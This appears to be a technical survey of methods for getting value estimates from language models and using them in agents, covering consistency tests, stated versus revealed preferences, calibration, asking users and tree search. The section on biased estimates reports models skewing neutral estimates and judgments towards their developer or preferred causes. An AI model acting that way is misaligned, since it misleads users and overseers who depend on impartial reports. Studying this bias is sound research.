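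Merit estimates for very different outcomes should come from pairwise choices that allow "neither" as an answer, with enough repetitions to reveal weak preferences and some comparisons held back as a test. New outcomes will keep appearing in an open-ended environment, but each can be added to an existing scale without a full round of comparisons. Placing one among 500 ranked outcomes by binary search takes about nine comparisons, or 180 queries if each pair is presented ten times in each order. When other people write the descriptions and stand to gain from the result, direct ratings may be safer, even though they produce many ties.

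## Testing the estimates before relying on them

A language model will give a value estimate for almost anything, even when it has no basis for one, so a designer needs to test the estimates before an agent acts on them. The easiest tests require only more queries to the same model. More informative tests require a record of what the model does, how the agent fares, or what people would choose.

### Reordering and rewording

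A key is worth the same whether it is option A or option B. If swapping the options changes which one the model chooses, something other than the key influenced its choice. In the hotel study described above, swapping the two rooms in every dilemma tripled the price that GPT-4o's choices implied for a harbour view.

It is better to test for this kind of bias by comparing how often the model picks an option in each order. Counting how many answers change can hide the bias. A model that picks a key over a lamp 80% of the time in either order will give different answers to the two orders 32% of the time by chance alone. A model that picks the key 95% of the time when it comes first, but only 65% of the time when it comes second, will give different answers 36.5% of the time. That is hardly more, although the order strongly affects its choice. With 20 answers in each order, the 30-point difference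 between the second model's two rates is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Rewording is harder to test because there is no complete list of wordings. A designer can write several versions of the question and treat the spread of the answers as a margin of error. Changing the answer format is a more demanding form of this test. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible recipients of a donation, and separately asked each model to rank 36 of them at once. For every model, the ranking derived from the paired choices and the direct ranking had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92. The models could also sort the names alphabetically almost without error, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the rankings weren't arbitrary lists.

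Rankings are easy to compare across formats, but ratings can be compared only if they share a zero point. For this reason, *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a forum post that fits Bradley-Terry ratings to models' choices between tasks, sets the rating of opting out to 0. An agent's designer could do the same by adding "do nothing" to the options and setting its rating to 0. A positive rating would then mean that the model prefers the action to doing nothing.

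If the estimates pass these tests, they don't depend on the changes the designer tried, but they may still be wrong. A model that overrates shiny objects, for example, may do so whatever order the options are listed in. If they fail only because near-ties change, the agent loses little by picking the wrong option. But wording can have large effects. In *Motif*, rewording the prompt changed how the trained agent behaved, as a later section describes.

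### Self-consistency

Stable answers can still contradict each other, so that no single utility function reproduces them all. Ford and colleagues tested dollar amounts for such contradictions by comparing answers to two kinds of query. Answers to item queries give the most a user would pay, and answers to offer-pair queries give the price change that would make two offers equally good.

They assume that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. If item $x$ costs $p$ and item $y$ costs $q$, the answer to the offer-pair query should be

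$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

where a positive $r$ means that $y$ could cost more and still be as good a deal as $x$.

Suppose a model's value estimates are \$400 for flight X and \$460 for flight Y, and the tickets cost \$300 and \$330. By these estimates, the user gains \$100 from buying X and \$130 from buying Y, so a direct comparison should give Y an advantage of +\$30. If the direct comparison gives −\$20 instead, Y would have to become \$20 cheaper to match X. The agent would then buy Y if it relied on the item values, but X if it relied on the direct comparison.

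Fitting a compromise still leaves the agent's choice dependent on an arbitrary decision about weights. The least-squares fit values X at \$416.67 and Y at \$443.33, missing each of the three answers by \$16.67. X now comes out ahead by \$3.33. But if the designer gives the item values 50% more weight, Y comes out ahead, even though the original fit error is only 5.3% of the average price.

Ford and colleagues checked for this kind of disagreement between formats and for disagreement between paths. The path test uses only offer-pair queries and inserts a third offer, M, between X and Y. If the answer from X to M is +\$15 and the answer from M to Y is −\$5, the direct answer from X to Y should be +\$10.

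They ran both tests on flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three short descriptions of a user's preferences for each. One user, for example, mainly wants a low fare. Each of the six models answered 300 queries 15 times, for 4,500 calls per model. The researchers then fitted the best single utility function to each of the nine combinations of domain and user, and tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. Five models failed in all nine cases, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

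| Model | Fit error, flights | Fit error, apartments | Fit error, hotels | Formats disagree | Preference reverses | Paths disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
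| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

The fit errors are percentages of the average price. The other columns show how often the tests found a disagreement larger than chance would explain. A reversal means the two formats favoured opposite offers, each by a statistically significant margin.

Errors were 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels, compared with 1.6% to 6.1% for flights and apartments. Yet hotels accounted for only one of the 19 reversals across all models, while flights accounted for 12. The hotel rooms cost \$100, \$550 or \$1,000 a night and had from half a star to five stars, so the offers were probably different enough that even a large error rarely changed which one ranked first. For an agent, the size of an error matters less than its size relative to the gap between the options.

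Qwen 3.6 27B has the fewest detected disagreements but the largest error for hotels. Its answers may have varied more from call to call. Such variation makes inconsistency harder to detect, so a model that passes such a test isn't necessarily consistent.

Ford and colleagues divided four gradual changes, such as an increase in an apartment's floor area, into more and more steps. For every model, the disagreement was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose from 8% of the price to 36%. Four changes are too few to establish a general rule, but an agent that adds up many small value differences along a route could accumulate error in the same way.

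The study can't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the user wants, because it includes no human data. People are also inconsistent about prices, perhaps equally so. And a user with a fixed budget could have a good reason to give conflicting answers, since the formula assumes a dollar is always worth the same to them. But the results suggest that an agent can rely more on the order of a model's preferences than on their size. Slama and colleagues found that rankings agreed closely across formats, while Ford and colleagues found that dollar amounts often didn't.

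### Stated values and actual choices

A designer can ask a model what it values or infer its values from its choices. Economists call the results stated and revealed preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in medical diagnosis, where a decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

The model sees a patient's details and can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate query, it estimates the probability $p$ that the patient is ill. The researchers assume a loss of $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for a missed illness and $c_{defer}$ for deferring. The expected loss is therefore $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing, $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling out and $c_{defer}$ for deferring, and a rational decision-maker picks the action with the smallest expected loss.

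The losses from each outcome determine the probabilities at which the decision changes, so we can infer the losses from the decisions. For example, a model might rule out an illness when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, diagnosing at 50% has an expected loss of 0.5. Deferring must be equally bad at that threshold, so its loss is also 0.5. At 12.5%, ruling out the illness must be as bad as deferring, so a missed illness has a loss of 0.5/0.125, or 4.

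Real decisions don't switch so cleanly. Yamin and colleagues therefore used a multinomial logit model, in which the probability of an action falls smoothly as its expected loss $L$ rises:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}}$$

They chose the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because their overall scale also reflects how noisy the decisions are.

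They applied this to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, and asked each model to state its own cost ratios. Then they calculated how often each model's decision matched the best decision under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model states in general | Costs it states for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
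|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of themselves were mostly inaccurate. All of them tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. If the model in the example above reported a penalty of 20 for a missed illness instead of 4, it should rule out the illness only when the probability is below 2.5%. The reported penalty would therefore give the wrong prediction of the model's decision for every patient whose probability of illness is between 2.5% and 12.5%.

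The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because they are scored on the same decisions the researchers used to fit them. Even so, they match Llama 4 Scout's decisions barely better than the model's own account of each case does. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, so a designer can learn little from those results about how these models weigh the other two mistakes.

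Including a model's own probability estimate in the prompt made its decisions much more consistent, raising consistency from 74.6% to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. It also changed the fitted penalties. The models became more decisive, as if deferring carried a larger penalty. A designer who adds a better probability to the prompt may therefore unintentionally change the model's priorities.

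Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's fitted costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each instruction would reduce losses if the model followed it perfectly, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the model's decisions after the instruction, partly because those costs were derived from the decisions being predicted. An agent's designer should therefore refit the costs after giving such an instruction, instead of assuming that the model has adopted the costs it was given.

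### Predicting what a model does

A diagnosis is still an answer to a question about which option to choose. A harder test is whether a model's preferences affect its work when nobody asks about them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by offering outcomes that the models had ranked high or low to the seven models whose choices its fitted utilities had predicted well.

The researchers asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving people of a particular nationality from a terminal illness. Each comparison paired two entries for the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

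Across 8,400 comparisons, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

The judges could still see differences in quality. Entries written after an added appeal for a strong effort won 76.8% of the time, and entries written when the model was called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. When the prize was tied to a harmful cause, entries won 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So the models could write better or worse, and the stakes sometimes mattered, but the models' own rankings made no detectable difference.

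One objection is that an essay prize isn't a believable way to save lives. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum discussion of the study, a commenter conceded that it is hard to put human lives at stake in such a task and keep it realistic. The reply was that a more explicit scenario might cue the models to do what the researchers wanted. The study also left out the most capable models of the time because of their cost.

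Slama and colleagues found a similar split between advice and performance. Models tended to advise users to donate to the recipients the models preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is unsurprising, because asking which recipient a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one a user should support. The models also refused more often to give advice when the recipients ranked lower in their preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

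When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, the models' preferences among recipients mattered much less. Two models did slightly better for recipients they liked, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. For one of the models that improved, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. Longer tasks with software tools showed no effect, but there were too few trials to detect a small one.

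Preferences have a clearer influence when the model chooses between options with no right answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving the model a clock as a source of randomness only lowered the correlation to 0.53, because the model often saw the time before deciding how to convert it into a choice. With a simulated coin, the correlation was 0.14.

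In an exploratory test, the same researchers found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is evidence that a model's preferences can affect its effort as well as its choices, but the writing tasks show that a designer can't assume they will.

Choices don't always follow elicited preferences either, especially when several goals conflict. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared answers to 15 sets of economic choice questions with play in three games about shared resources. They described both with the same utility function, which apart from a constant scale is

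$$U = \theta_m[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

where $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ is its partner's money and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_a$ measures altruism. At 0 the model cares only about its own money, and at 0.5 it cares equally about both players'.

Suppose contributing one token to a common fund returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, so the contributor has a net loss of 0.5. If only money matters, a player with $\theta_a = 0.5$ should contribute, because $0.5 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.15$ is positive. A player with $\theta_a = 0$ should keep the token.

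In the choice questions, all three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5. In the games it was close to 0, and the models also gave the environment less weight. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, since the models kept more money than their elicited preferences predicted even in the final round. Some of the difference may come from wording. The questions mentioned real causes, while the games counted abstract environmental units, and the researchers used only one description of each game.

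The researchers gave the models various personas, such as one that cares only about the environment, and used their play to estimate both their preferences and their tendency to make mistakes. In most comparisons, estimates from one game predicted a model's moves in another at least as accurately as assuming that it played perfectly according to its persona. The persona instructions were sometimes a poor guide to how models played. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another.

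### When the model acts and when a rule does

When a language model controls an agent, the values elicited from the model are weak evidence of what the agent will do. A model that ranks honesty above speed may still cut corners under a deadline, and a model with disturbing preferences between countries may show no sign of them in its work. The designer therefore has to test the model's behaviour in situations like the ones it will face.

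The gap matters less when the model only supplies estimates and a separate program chooses the action. The program will fetch the key because the key has the highest estimate, whether or not the prospect of getting it would have affected the language model's own actions.

However, a program that acts on a model's preferences can give them more influence than they had in the model. If a model picks one outcome over another 55% of the time, it hardly has a preference between them, but a program that always takes the higher-rated outcome will choose the same one every time. So the finding that preferred outcomes don't improve a model's essays is no reason to think the same preferences would be harmless in a planner.

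A model's values can also bias estimates that are supposed to be neutral. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. Most models shifted their estimates towards answers that would send the donation to the good cause. In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering one in OpenAI.

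The bias also appeared when models acted as judges. The researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code sets of four mathematical proofs, all written by one model but labelled as the work of four different models. It picked the proof attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. An unbiased judge would pick each in 25%. On a set of general questions, telling the agents to read only what was appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to read only the questions and answers removed it in both. Where possible, a designer should leave out of the prompt anything that shouldn't affect the estimate.

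### Calibration against outcomes and human judgement

A model can pass every test of stability and consistency and still be wrong about the environment, so a designer can also check its progress estimates against the agent's record of successes. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds. For example, the agent should succeed from about 70% of the states where the model predicts a 70% chance of success.

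To measure calibration error, a designer groups similar predictions, compares each group's average prediction with the agent's success rate in that group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of states in each group. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of success in each of 40 states, and the agent succeeds in 24 of them, or 60%. It predicts a 30% chance in each of another 60 states, and the agent succeeds in 12, or 20%. The calibration error is $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

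Good calibration isn't enough to make an estimate useful. The agent succeeded in 36 of the 100 states, so a model that always answered 36% would have a calibration error of zero but couldn't help the agent choose between any two states. The overconfident model at least gives the better group higher estimates. Designers therefore need to check calibration and ranking separately.

Reliable success rates require a lot of data. Yamin and colleagues estimated the true probability of illness from groups of at least 300 similar patients, which keeps the standard error to no more than about three percentage points. With 20 similar states, the standard error can reach eleven points. The success rate also depends on the agent's policy. A correction based on the agent's early attempts will make the estimates too low once the agent has learned to use the key, so the designer has to repeat the check as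 the agent improves.

Merit estimates have no such outcome to compare with, so they are usually compared with human judgement instead. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

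That result is encouraging, but agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other is easier than it sounds. If 70% of people prefer one life and 30% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always names the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time, without knowing anything about that person. The comparison therefore supports using a model to estimate what most people would want, but an assistant whose user is in the minority needs to know what that user would want.

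A model can also match people on average but differ from them on a particular kind of choice. Goli and Singh, cited by Reusens and colleagues, found that language models were less patient than people when choosing between sooner and later rewards. An agent that has to decide how long to keep looking for a key would need a separate check of how its model weighs delay.

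## Choosing actions with the estimates, one step or several steps ahead

The simplest way for an agent to turn reliable estimates into decisions is to score every available action and take the highest-scoring one. But an action can be the right next step and still be beyond the agent's abilities, and a language model that has no information about the agent's body or surroundings can't identify such actions.

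### Ranking the available actions

To choose a kitchen robot's next skill, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, multiplied each skill's usefulness by its feasibility. Usefulness is the probability a language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step of the instruction. Feasibility is the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state, estimated by a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a failed skill makes no progress, the product is proportional to the chance that the skill makes progress.

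Suppose the robot has to open a locked door, and the key has fallen behind a cabinet. "Pick up the key" has a usefulness of 0.9 but a feasibility of 0.2, so it scores 0.18. "Move the cabinet" has a usefulness of 0.5 and a feasibility of 0.8, so it scores 0.40, and the robot moves the cabinet first. The program then adds that step to the prompt and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

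The method, called SayCan, produced a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74% of the 101 instructions. Choosing actions by usefulness alone reduced correct plans to 67%. The drop was largest for instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when part of the job was already done. Correct plans for these instructions fell from 64% to 18%. When the researchers removed the language model and matched each instruction to the nearest known skill, performance fell further, and the robot completed 9% of the instructions.

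Ranking can also shorten a long list of actions for an agent to choose from. In *Language Guided Exploration for RL Agents in Text Environments*, Golchha, Yerawar and colleagues (2024) used a text game with about 2,000 valid actions at each step. They trained a small language model on solved examples to match actions to task descriptions, and it ranked the correct action about seventh on average. A reinforcement learning agent that usually chose from the top 50 had a mean return of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the same agent without the shortlist. The ranking was based only on the task description, not the current state of the game, so the agent still had to learn when each action was useful.

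### Weighing the cost of failure

SayCan's product treats every failure as equally harmless. An agent that could break something should compare expected utilities instead:

$$EU(a) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the facts the agent doesn't know. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the example of paying 50 for certain to avoid a 20% risk of losing 300. Doing nothing costs 60 on average, so it is better to pay.

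It is useful to know how wrong the 20% could be before the choice changes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that with a single uncertain event, the expected utility of each action is a straight line, $U_i(p) = u_i + p\,d_i$, where $p$ is the event's probability. Two actions are equally good where their lines cross:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{u_j - u_i}{d_i - d_j}$$

In the example, the lines cross at 50/300, or 16.7%, and the agent needs an accurate probability only near that point. An estimate of 20% leads to the wrong decision if it is four points too high, while an estimate of 80% could be 60 points too high and still lead to the right one.

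*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calculates expected utility entirely from a language model's answers. For a farmer deciding what to plant, the model lists the unknown factors, such as the weather, and several plausible values for each. It rates how likely each value is, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities and draws sample futures from them. The model then ranks small batches of crop-and-future pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit converts the rankings into utilities, and the program picks the crop with the highest average utility. On farming and investment decisions, DeLLMa was up to 40% more accurate than other ways of prompting the same models.

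Keeping probabilities and utilities separate lets a person correct one without changing the other. If the probability of a drought looks too high, the farmer can lower it and recompute. But the method draws each factor independently, so if droughts tend to raise crop prices, it will pair droughts with low prices too often.

A more basic concern is that gaps between Bradley-Terry utilities measure how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, not how much better that outcome is. A model that always prefers \$101 to \$100 would produce a large gap for a trivial gain, which would distort the averages. The lottery tests in *Utility Engineering* suggest that the problem is milder for more capable models, but a designer should still test the utilities on gambles like the ones the agent will face.

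### When to ask a person

If two actions come out close, the agent can ask a person. Many systems do this whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that such a threshold ignores what is at stake. They compare the cost of asking with the improvement an answer would bring. Let $V(b)$ be the expected utility of the best action under the agent's current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ its beliefs after hearing answer $y$. A question is worth asking if

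$$\sum_y p(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of bothering the person.

Suppose a caretaker has asked for a key, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance he means the brass one and a 40% chance he means the steel one. Fetching the right key is worth 10 and fetching the wrong one is worth nothing. Fetching the brass key now has an expected value of 6, while asking which key he means and then fetching it is worth 10, so asking adds 4. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask. If the right key is worth only 1, asking adds only 0.4, so the agent should guess, even though it is as confident as before.

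Asking the person a question helps when the agent's estimates are close because they depend on something the person knows. Closeness alone is not enough. If either key would open the door, both keys have the same estimate and no answer can improve the choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. In each task, a person knows facts missing from the agent's records, and a solver computes how much worse the agent's decision would be without each fact, so nobody has to judge which questions were sensible.

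*When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses an even simpler model. A user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences, the system asks about $k$ of them and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is $n - k - B$, where $B$ is the number of wrong guesses. A random guess is right half the time, so asking about a preference unrelated to the others prevents at most half an error on average but lowers utility by a full point. A question is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also improves the guesses about other preferences. For example, someone who wants a quiet hotel room may well also want one away from the lift.

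In Dong and colleagues' system, the language model proposes the questions, predicts the answers and estimates how each answer would change its beliefs. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The system has no threshold to tune, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

This calculation is unreliable when the model is overconfident, which is common, as the previous sections showed. If the model assigns the brass key a 95% probability when 60% would be right, the question seems to be worth only 0.5, so the agent doesn't ask it. Overconfidence therefore makes the agent skip the questions it most needs to ask. The agent also evaluates one question at a time, so it misses pairs of questions that are useful only together.

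### Choosing for a particular user

Asking the user works for one or two missing facts, but a person choosing among hundreds of flights can't answer a question about each. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye et al., 2025) compares two ways for a language model to apply priorities that the user describes once, in ordinary language.

In LISTEN-U, the model turns the description into a weight for each numerical attribute, such as price or flight time. A program scores every option by its weighted sum and gives the top-scoring option to the model, which critiques it and adjusts the weights. For instance, if that option is cheap but leaves at 5 a.m., the model can put more weight on departure time. In LISTEN-T, the model chooses the best option from each of several random batches, then chooses the overall winner from those.

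A weighted sum represents some preferences poorly. It scores \$101 headphones almost the same as \$99 ones, even if the user's limit is \$100. To measure the problem, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each dataset and counted how often the top-scoring option was on a list that a person had ranked by hand. It was on the list 34% of the time for one set of flights, but only 0.15% of the time for university exam timetables. When they removed the strict requirements from the headphone request, the share for headphones rose from 5.5% to 24.4%. LISTEN-U did significantly better without those requirements, while LISTEN-T did about equally well with both requests.

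LISTEN-T has a different limitation, because its batches leave out most of a long list. With 24 batches of 32 drawn from 4,938 timetables, the best timetable has a 14% chance of appearing in at least one batch. At least one of the 11 hand-ranked timetables has an 82% chance of appearing, so the method is better at finding a good option than the best one. Both methods tended to beat asking the model to rank the whole list at once. However, the rankings for each domain came from a single person. When four other people tried to choose from the same descriptions, many of their top choices weren't on that person's list, so a written description evidently doesn't settle which options are best.

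Sometimes there is no list of options, because each one has to be built or simulated before anyone can judge it. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. After each round of experiments, the user comments freely on the results, and a language model uses the comments to predict which result in each of many pairs the user would prefer. To estimate the user's utility from these predictions, LILO fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both a value and its uncertainty. It then uses a standard formula to select the next experiments, favouring options that look good or are still uncertain.

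A comment such as "A lighter car is better, but not if it's less safe in a crash" applies to every design, not only the two in a pairwise comparison. In the tests, one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, especially in the early rounds. Asking the language model to choose between two designs also led to better results than asking it for numerical scores.

The researchers also had the language model propose the next experiments, using the same comments and fitted utilities. It sometimes started well but generally improved little over the rounds. This supports using the model to judge and a separate program to choose the experiments. However, another copy of the same model played the user, working from a written description of the correct utility function. Real people are less consistent and may not know what they want until they see it, so a single comment is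 probably less valuable in practice.

### Searching a tree of possible actions

A key is useless until the agent reaches the door, so an agent that looks one step ahead will pick it up only if the estimate already accounts for the door. Tree search works out the later steps explicitly:

1. The language model proposes several actions from the current state.
2. The agent tries each one, or a model predicts the state it would lead to.
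3. The language model scores each new state.
4. The program passes scores and final results back to the earlier states that led to them.
5. The program uses the updated values to decide which state to explore next, and repeats the cycle.

A trained network can supply the scores instead, as the Q-value network in QLASS does, but a prompted model needs no training data from the environment.

The program can't simply keep exploring the state with the highest value, because early scores are unreliable. Monte Carlo tree search usually adds a bonus for states it has rarely visited. The standard rule, called UCT, picks the state $s$ with the highest

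$$UCT(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the state's current value, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to the state before it, and $w$ sets the size of the bonus. After each attempt, the program averages the final reward into the value of every state along the path.

Suppose an agent can walk down a corridor, which the language model scores at 0.7, or search a storeroom, which it scores at 0.5. Reaching the locked door at the end of the corridor earns a partial reward of 0.5, and finding the key in the storeroom earns the full reward of 1. If we count each initial score as one visit and set $w$ to 1, the search goes as follows.

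| Attempt | Corridor: value, visits | Corridor: UCT | Storeroom: value, visits | Storeroom: UCT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 1 visit | 1.53 | 0.50, 1 visit | 1.33 | Corridor, reward 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60, 2 visits | 1.34 | 0.50, 1 visit | 1.55 | Storeroom, reward 1 |

Without the bonus, the agent would never find the key. The average of 0.7 and any number of 0.5s stays above 0.5, so the corridor would always look slightly better than the storeroom. In this tree, any $w$ above about 0.33 corrects the language model's mistake on the second attempt.

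An agent can also pass back the maximum value instead of the average. If the storeroom has four shelves and the key is on one, the average result of searching a shelf is 0.25, but an agent that knows which shelf to choose can get 1. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), recommends passing back the maximum when a reliable test shows whether an attempt succeeded, and the average when scores are noisy. The maximum of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate, and this problem gets worse the harder an agent optimises.

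### How much the language model's score contributes

Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, was an early version of this kind of search. The model proposes several next steps in its reasoning and scores each partial solution, and the program drops the weak ones. RAP, from the same year, adds Monte Carlo tree search and has the language model also predict the next state. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead has the agent carry out each action and score the state after seeing what happened. Koh and colleagues applied tree search to web agents in 2024.

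Zhou and colleagues ran the three methods with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions that required looking up facts in Wikipedia, and on a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 32% | 8% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 39% | 20% |
| RAP | 54% | 40% |
| Language Agent Tree Search | 63% | 44% |

On a simulated shopping site, Language Agent Tree Search raised the average score from 53.8 to 75.9 out of 100, but the share of purchases that met every requirement rose only from 28% to 38%.

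Only some of these gains come from value estimates. In the question task, the environment told the agent whether each answer was right, so repeated attempts would help even without scores. Running the agent many times without a tree raised its accuracy from 32% to 38%. Removing the language model's score from the tree search lowered accuracy from 63% to 37%, which is no better than repeated attempts without a tree. Replacing Monte Carlo search with a simpler search that follows one branch at a time gave 42%. Removing the model's written reflections on its failures gave 58%, but with 100 questions, the drop from 63% could be chance.

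This is the clearest evidence here that a prompted value estimate can make search work, but it comes from one old model and one task. The same paper's programming results provide less evidence about value estimates, because the search used the share of tests each program passed as its reward.

Searching with poor scores can give worse results than not searching at all. According to Wei and colleagues, search routinely improves results on mathematics and programming problems by 10% to 40%, because a program can check the answers. In open-ended tasks without such a check, the gains are usually marginal. If the scores barely correlate with success, a longer search finds more states that score well for the wrong reasons, and accuracy can fall. Producing better scores also leaves less computing time for exploration, and the survey suggests using roughly 20% to 30% of the total for evaluation.

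An agent exploring an unfamiliar building falls between these cases. It can check whether a door has opened, but not whether exploring the east wing was worth the time. Search is therefore most promising over short sequences of actions that end in a result the agent can observe.

### Leaving the search to the model

Newer models write long chains of reasoning that consider many possible moves. If they use this reasoning to choose their moves, an external search might be unnecessary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had language models play a four-in-a-row board game and reconstructed the tree of moves that each of 14 models considered in its reasoning.

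The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, while earlier research put human players at four to six. The researchers then tried to predict each chosen move from the tree using two formulas. The first passed values back from the deepest positions, as a proper search would. The second used only the position immediately after each candidate move, and it predicted the moves better for every model. In the 1,748 cases where the formulas disagreed and one of them was right, the second was right 1,236 times.

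To test whether the written reasoning affected the choice of move, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final conclusion, changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well changed the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

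If models generate distant consequences but don't act on them, a program that passes the values back would supply the missing step. This is a good argument for external search, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may ignore positions many moves ahead because their predictions of them are unreliable. In that case, passing the values back would spread the errors. The study covers only one game and excludes proprietary models, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Stronger models may well plan differently.

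*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree but doesn't score the states in it. The agent saves its state at intervals with a short summary, and the language model reads all the summaries and chooses which state to return to and what to do there. The researchers argue that a score rates each state in isolation, although a state's usefulness depends on what the agent has found in other branches. For example, a storeroom is worth searching only until the key turns up elsewhere. A score also gives no guidance on how to continue from the selected state.

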